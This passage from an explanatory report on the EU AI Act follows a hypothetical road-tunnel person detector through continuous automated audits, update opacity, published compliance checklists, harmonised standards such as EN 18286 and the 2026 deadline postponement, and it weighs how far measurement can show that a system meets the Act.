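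| Cybersecurity | Share of frames with a valid time stamp | Video network log | Every hour |
| Record-keeping | Share of alarms logged with version and visibility | Event log | Every day |
| Human oversight | Time to answer a test call | Control-room phone log | Every week |

A new version, a changed setting, new lamps or a metric that crosses its limit should trigger a new round of checks. Each report would show the result, the version and the date, and a failed check would go to a named person who can stop the update.

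ETSI says that the framework can detect non-conformities "in real time". In the tunnel, this is realistic for a missing time stamp but not for the miss rate in smoke, which the provider still has to measure with staged crossings. The hourly and weekly checks only cover conditions that make a miss more likely.

Frequent checks also produce failures by chance. If the software checks 20 metrics every week and each has a 1% chance of failing when nothing is wrong, the provider will see about ten false failures a year. It could repeat a failed check before acting on it, but repeating only the failed checks would cause it to miss some real problems.

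### What a metric leaves out

Some requirements are hard to measure. A control-room operator may answer every test call within ten seconds and still not be watching the screens. The instructions for use may have a good readability score but not mention that the detector works poorly in smoke. An audit can include human judgements for such requirements, but then it is no longer fully automatic or continuous.

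Where measurement is possible, someone has to choose the metric. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method determines the right metrics, thresholds or scores, and want providers to justify their choices in the conformity documents. Automation makes a poor choice more persuasive by repeating the same test. If the filmed crossings include nobody lying down, 52 weekly passes provide no more evidence about people lying on the road than the first pass did.

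A provider that runs its own audit also has an interest in passing. The Act already lets the tunnel provider assess itself, so CABCA doesn't create this problem, and an automatic, dated log may be easier for an authority to check than a yearly report. But the provider still chooses the footage and writes the software. It could reduce suspicion by giving a sealed set of crossings to an outside laboratory, which would run each new version on them.

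### When users can't see what an update changed

An update can stay within every limit and still make the system's users worse at their jobs. One cause is what Ferrario and Hatherley call "update opacity", where a user can't tell why the new version gives a different answer from the old one for the same input. The relevant information may not have been recorded, or it may be inaccessible to the user, too technical, or too long to read in an emergency.

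Suppose the tunnel has ten camera zones with equal numbers of people. In smoke, the detector misses 5% of people in zone 7 and 0.5% in each of the other zones. The control-room operator knows this from experience, so he or she watches zone 7 on smoky nights and spots four out of five of the people the detector misses there. An update then fixes zone 7 but raises the miss rate in zone 3 to 5%.

| | Before the update | After the update |
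|---|---|---|
| Missed by the detector | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| Missed by both detector and operator | 0.55% | 0.91% |

The detector's average hasn't changed, so it would pass an audit of that average. But the share of people nobody notices has risen by about two-thirds because the operator is watching the wrong screen.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the Act is too coarse. It identifies changes that need a new assessment, but many permitted changes still affect how far people should rely on a system. Telling users about every change would not work, since they would stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for disclosure, with information tailored to each audience. After this update, the control room might get one line: "In smoke, watch zone 3 instead of zone 7." An authority would need more, such as a list of the test clips on which the old and new versions disagree.

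They also describe a way to track the system as a whole. The provider takes a set of measurements m at time t, such as accuracy and robustness, and a function L sorts them into a few levels:

T(t) = L(m(t)).

In Ferrario and Hatherley's simplest example, the only measurement is accuracy, and the level changes at 0.68 and 0.9. A fall to a lower level calls for action, while changes within a level may call only for disclosure. They prefer fixed steps to a smooth curve because small fluctuations shouldn't keep changing the level. But a system whose accuracy moves between 0.899 and 0.901 would still change level each time it crosses 0.9. The provider could avoid this by lowering the level when accuracy falls below 0.9 and restoring it only at 0.92.

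The provider has to disclose the update to the deployer, who may be the only one able to see that it has disrupted a working routine. In the tunnel example, the provider would need to ask the control room staff what they rely on before choosing the thresholds. Otherwise, the provider might never measure the zones separately.

### Why a passed audit is not a conformity assessment

Under the Act, a conformity assessment must demonstrate whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and Article 43 prescribes the procedure. For the tunnel detector, that procedure is internal control under Annex VI. The provider checks its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. An automated audit can supply evidence for each check, but it does not complete the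 procedure.

Following TS 104 008 does not give a presumption of conformity, because it is neither a harmonised standard nor one of the Commission's common specifications.

The audit alone also can't show whether an update was a substantial modification. If the operator starts using the detector to time road workers' breaks, the miss rate, time stamps and logs may all stay within their limits, but the system needs a new conformity assessment because its purpose has changed. If the lamps change, several metrics may fall outside their limits even though nobody has modified the system. The provider then has to correct the problem, and if it retrains the system, someone has to compare the retraining with the plan from the first assessment.

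## How much of what the Act requires do these methods cover?

Under internal control, the tunnel provider has to compare its own evidence with each of the Act's requirements. The table makes this comparison for eight articles, and for each one, some question remains that neither a measurement nor a document can settle.

| Article | Measured | Documented | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Miss rates from random crossings, expected harms a year | Hazards, rated attacks, measures, residual risks | Whether 0.016 harms a year is acceptable |
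| 10, data | Share of pictures for each posture and smoke density, how often labellers disagree | Where the footage came from and who labelled it | Whether the data are representative enough |
| 11, technical documentation | Almost nothing | Safety case, test reports, design | Whether an authority can assess the system from the file |
| 12, record-keeping | Share of alarms logged with version and visibility | List of events the system logs | Which events are worth logging |
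| 14, human oversight | Time to answer a test call | Instructions, training, stop controls | Whether the person watching could really step in |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Miss rates, loss of accuracy in smoke, results of attempted break-ins | Choice of metrics, disturbances and attacks | Which level is "appropriate" |
| 17, quality management | Share of internal audits done on time | Procedures and responsibilities | Whether the procedures work in practice |
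| 72, post-market monitoring | People on the carriageway, hours of smoke, reported misses | Monitoring plan | When the data justify a change |

Reliability estimates, robustness measurements, functional tests and attack ratings mostly serve Articles 9 and 15. Monitoring during operation supplies figures for Articles 12 and 72, and a safety case structures the Article 11 file. There is much less to measure for Articles 14 and 17. This is natural for quality management (Article 17), which consists of procedures, but more worrying for human oversight (Article 14), because whether a person can prevent an accident is a question of fact.

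### A mapping with 66 checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) maps the duties for high-risk systems in much more detail. It groups them under 11 requirements. Seven come from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the paper adds four that the Act spells out, such as risk management and record-keeping. It then splits the 11 into 48 narrower requirements and attaches 66 checks, taken from ISO standards, data protection law, an auditors' manual and research papers.

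Each check is either a test, which examines how the system behaves, or a control, which examines procedures, documents and safeguards. It also has one or more targets: the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests. They include five of the seven checks on technical robustness, but one of the nine on risk management and none of the seven on human oversight. The low number of tests doesn't by itself make the mapping weak, because checks differ in how much work they take. A single test can take 60 nights in a tunnel, while a control may take five minutes.

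The wording of the tests is a bigger problem. None of the 13 tests has a pass mark. One requires only that the system has been "exposed to extreme loads or edge cases", so a detector could satisfy it even if it missed every person during that exposure. The drift test requires the provider to have a way to monitor changes in the data, but doesn't require that the monitoring works.

The checks on risk management also omit a central duty in Article 9. Buscemi and colleagues mention that residual risks must be acceptable, but none of the checks covers whether the provider set a limit beforehand or met it. Two of the nine checks are mainly about whether the system is high-risk.

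Elsewhere, the mapping includes checks that the Act doesn't require for high-risk systems. One confirms that users can switch AI functions on or off, and another that the organisation has appointed an independent ethics committee or officer. A driver who could switch off the tunnel detector would endanger everyone else. Buscemi and colleagues don't regard their list as exhaustive or binding, so a tunnel provider could drop such checks and record why.

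The researchers tried the mapping on a system that monitors a vehicle's internal network for signs of a cyberattack, which they are studying with the Swedish vehicle maker Scania. They describe how the checks apply under 10 of the 11 requirements. Some entries describe finished work. Engineers can override the system's decisions during development, and testers have tried synthetic attacks on it. Other entries are instructions for later, such as making the system fall back on simple rules when the model's confidence drops. The researchers give no detection rates. The case shows that engineers can translate the checks into tasks for a real product, but not that the product complies with the Act.

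It is also doubtful that this system is high-risk. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that it is, partly because they treat it as a safety component in critical infrastructure. The Commission's later draft guidelines exclude tools with a purely cybersecurity role from that category. Motor vehicles also fall under Section B of Annex I, and very little of the Act applies directly to AI systems in the products listed there.

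### Contracts and guiding questions

*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Kelly, Zafar and colleagues, 2024) translates each article of the Act's provisional text into quality attributes, which are properties that engineers already use to specify software. It starts from an international standard on the quality of AI systems and adds attributes the standard lacks, such as safety and human oversight. Article 15 becomes a list that includes functional correctness, fault tolerance and resistance, and Article 11 becomes traceability alone.

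They then use contracts to divide the work among the companies in a supply chain. Each company states what it assumes about the parts and information it receives, and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. In their example, the supplier of a car's traffic sign recognition needs documentation from the model's developer before it can guarantee its own documentation.

This would suit the tunnel well. The provider could guarantee that the detector misses at most 1 person in 100 below a stated smoke density, as long as the camera maker doesn't change the video compression without notice and the road operator cleans the lenses. If the detector began missing more people, the companies could check which assumption had failed. Article 25 of the Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council in 2026, gives the provider some leverage by requiring a written agreement with its suppliers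 that specifies the information and technical access the provider needs. Most free and open-source components are exempt.

A contract is only useful if the parties can tell when someone breaks it. Kelly and colleagues concede that fairness, transparency and adaptability lack precise metrics. One of their sample requirements is that an expert can understand the component's inner workings, but two experts could easily disagree about whether a component meets it. Their mapping also doesn't show how much of each article it covers.

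*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* turns Articles 9 to 15 and the annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items with 488 guiding questions. Academic researchers wrote them with developers and compliance staff at a bank, for recruitment systems that use another company's language model to read CVs and score applicants. Many of the questions would also work for other kinds of AI system. One is which conditions trigger a new round of risk management, and the tunnel provider could answer with new lamps, a new model version or a published attack.

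The toolkit also shows how much a provider's evidence depends on its supplier. A provider using an open model can analyse which features of a CV affect the score. If the model is closed, the provider can still vary applicants' profiles and compare the results, but the supplier only has to give it high-level documentation. Only the authorities get the fuller technical description. The provider is responsible for conformity either way. The tunnel provider trains its own detector, but it would have the same difficulty if it switched to a closed vision model that the supplier could update overnight.

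Nobody has yet studied how well the 488 questions work in practice, so it's unclear whether they reveal more problems than 50 would. Compliance tools also go out of date, just as test results do. For example, one of the questions is whether the provider complied with Article 10(5), which the 2026 amendment deleted. Its rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias are now in Article 4a.

For the tunnel, the contracts would be most useful when the provider negotiates with the camera maker. The questions would help most when the provider reviews its design. The 66 checks are the quickest way to find out whether any kind of evidence is missing entirely.

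### The largest gaps

**Thresholds.** Neither the Act nor any of these lists sets a maximum miss rate. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that sectors extend the mapping with their own metrics. For example, road tunnel authorities could agree that every detector must handle 1,497 randomly drawn crossings without a miss. Buyers could then compare products, although a test designed for a long Alpine tunnel might be excessive for a short underpass.

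**Human oversight.** Under Article 14, the people supervising a system must be able to understand its limits, step in and override it. The provider can easily test the override in the tunnel by having someone press the button and timing the signals. It is harder to find out whether the operator would notice if the detector missed someone.

The provider could test this by occasionally showing a recorded clip of a missed person on one of the control-room screens, while a colleague watches the live picture. If the operator noticed the person in each of 14 independent clips, that would support a success rate above 80% with 95% confidence. But the test would tend to overestimate this rate, because an operator who expects a test clip every week is probably more alert than one waiting for a real miss, which would happen about once in 15 years. For fully autonomous cars, Kelly and colleagues find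 it unclear what human oversight would mean.

**Fundamental rights.** Providers can measure whether a system makes more errors for one group than another, but they may need sensitive data to do it. Footage of wheelchair users could reveal information about their health. Article 4a lets a provider process such data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The tunnel provider should therefore try staged crossings with volunteers before it searches footage of real drivers.

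Other effects on rights are harder to check. One of the 66 checks is whether the system's design aligns with fundamental rights, which requires a legal opinion. The recruitment toolkit leaves to future work the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires of certain deployers. The road operator wouldn't have to do one, because Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure. Apart from any assessment under data protection law, the provider's own rating of the privacy risk might be the only one.

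### What a harmonised standard would change

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means an authority must assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless it has evidence otherwise. Without such a standard, the provider has to justify its own methods.

Publication alone does not create the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a published standard accurately reflects the Act, and only then submits it for reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

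So far this has happened for quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert lists its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its start as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

| Subject | Status | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Referenced since October 2026 | Yes, for what it covers |
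| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft of May 2026 | No |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft | No |
| Accuracy and robustness | Draft | No |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Draft of May 2026 | No |

CEN and CENELEC are also preparing an overview of how the standards fit together, which will not give a presumption of its own.

Even if the tunnel provider followed EN 18286 perfectly, it would have no presumption that its detector is accurate or its residual risk acceptable, because the standard covers quality management, which is in Article 17. It is unclear whether the standard gives a presumption even for that article. The European Commission's request for the standards describes the presumption from harmonised standards as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for the part of the Act that contains Article 17, in a provision on future standards.

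The remaining standards may be published with known faults. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to save time, which lets the standards bodies publish a draft without a formal vote if its public consultation ends with a positive result. They then address the comments in the next version. Suppose a disability organisation objects that the draft on accuracy lets providers report only an average miss rate. The standard could be published with that weakness, and providers could rely on it until the revision unless the Commission's review prevented this.

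Outsiders also find it hard to follow this work. After an inquiry that began in 2025, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission in November to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The argument over the delay

The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the deadline mainly because standards and authorities were not ready in time, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The timing of EN 18286 supports this explanation, as it became a harmonised standard ten weeks after the original deadline of 2 August 2026. If the deadline had not moved, the tunnel provider would have had to meet every requirement without a harmonised standard.

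The extra time could still be too short for the other standards. EN 18286 became a harmonised standard 94 days after it was adopted. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the others by the end of August 2027 for providers to rely on them when the requirements start to apply to the tunnel. Even then, a provider would have little time to repeat its smoke tests if a standard specified a different method.

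*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the real problem is that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, which the delay doesn't address. On this view, the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time.

The amendment removes some paperwork. For example, smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the template for monitoring plans will be voluntary. But it didn't change the wording of Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15, so Raposo is right that the core requirements are the same as before. That doesn't mean they are too strict. The tunnel provider might find a clear limit on collisions, even a strict one, easier to work with than an undefined duty to make the risk acceptable.

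The delay also means that the people the requirements should protect must wait longer for these protections. Until December 2027, a company can sell a tunnel detector tested on 12 crossings without breaching the high-risk rules, although other laws on safety and liability still apply.

More time should help with questions engineers can answer, such as how to report a miss rate or test for smoke. It is less likely to settle what level of risk is acceptable, because the draft on risk management deliberately leaves that decision to the provider.

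### The tunnel detector's file

The tunnel provider can use internal control under Annex VI with or without harmonised standards. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, as the European Parliament and Council note in the amendment.

Certain product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. If the product includes a high-risk AI system, they can use that option only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 does not cover all of these, so the drafts matter much more for these manufacturers.

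The tunnel provider's technical documentation might contain the following:

| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Detects people on the carriageway of lit two-lane tunnels and closes the tunnel, while someone watches the screens |
| Design | Network, cameras, signals and software version, with the hazard that each safeguard addresses |
| Data | Where the footage came from, who labelled it, and gaps such as too few people lying down |
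| Tests | 5,990 crossings in clear air and 299 in smoke or glare without a miss, with separate results for children and wheelchair users |
| Risk | 0.0154 harms a year against a limit of 0.016, the range of uncertainty, and the reasons for the limit |
| Security | The rated attacks, the measures against them and the next review date |
| Planned changes | Retraining up to four times a year, within fixed limits |
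| Monitoring | The plan for collecting smoke hours, people on the carriageway and missed detections |
| Standards | EN 18286 for quality management, and the provider's own methods for the rest |

The row on risk is the easiest to challenge. The estimate is only 4% below the limit, and its uncertainty range extends well above the limit. An authority could reasonably ask why the provider considered that good enough.

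Once the provider is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and can put the detector on the market. Nobody outside the company has to read the file first, but the provider must keep it available for ten years. An authority might not ask for it until after an accident, when investigators will want to know what the provider knew on the day of the sale. The provider should therefore keep each dated version of the file instead of overwriting it after every update.
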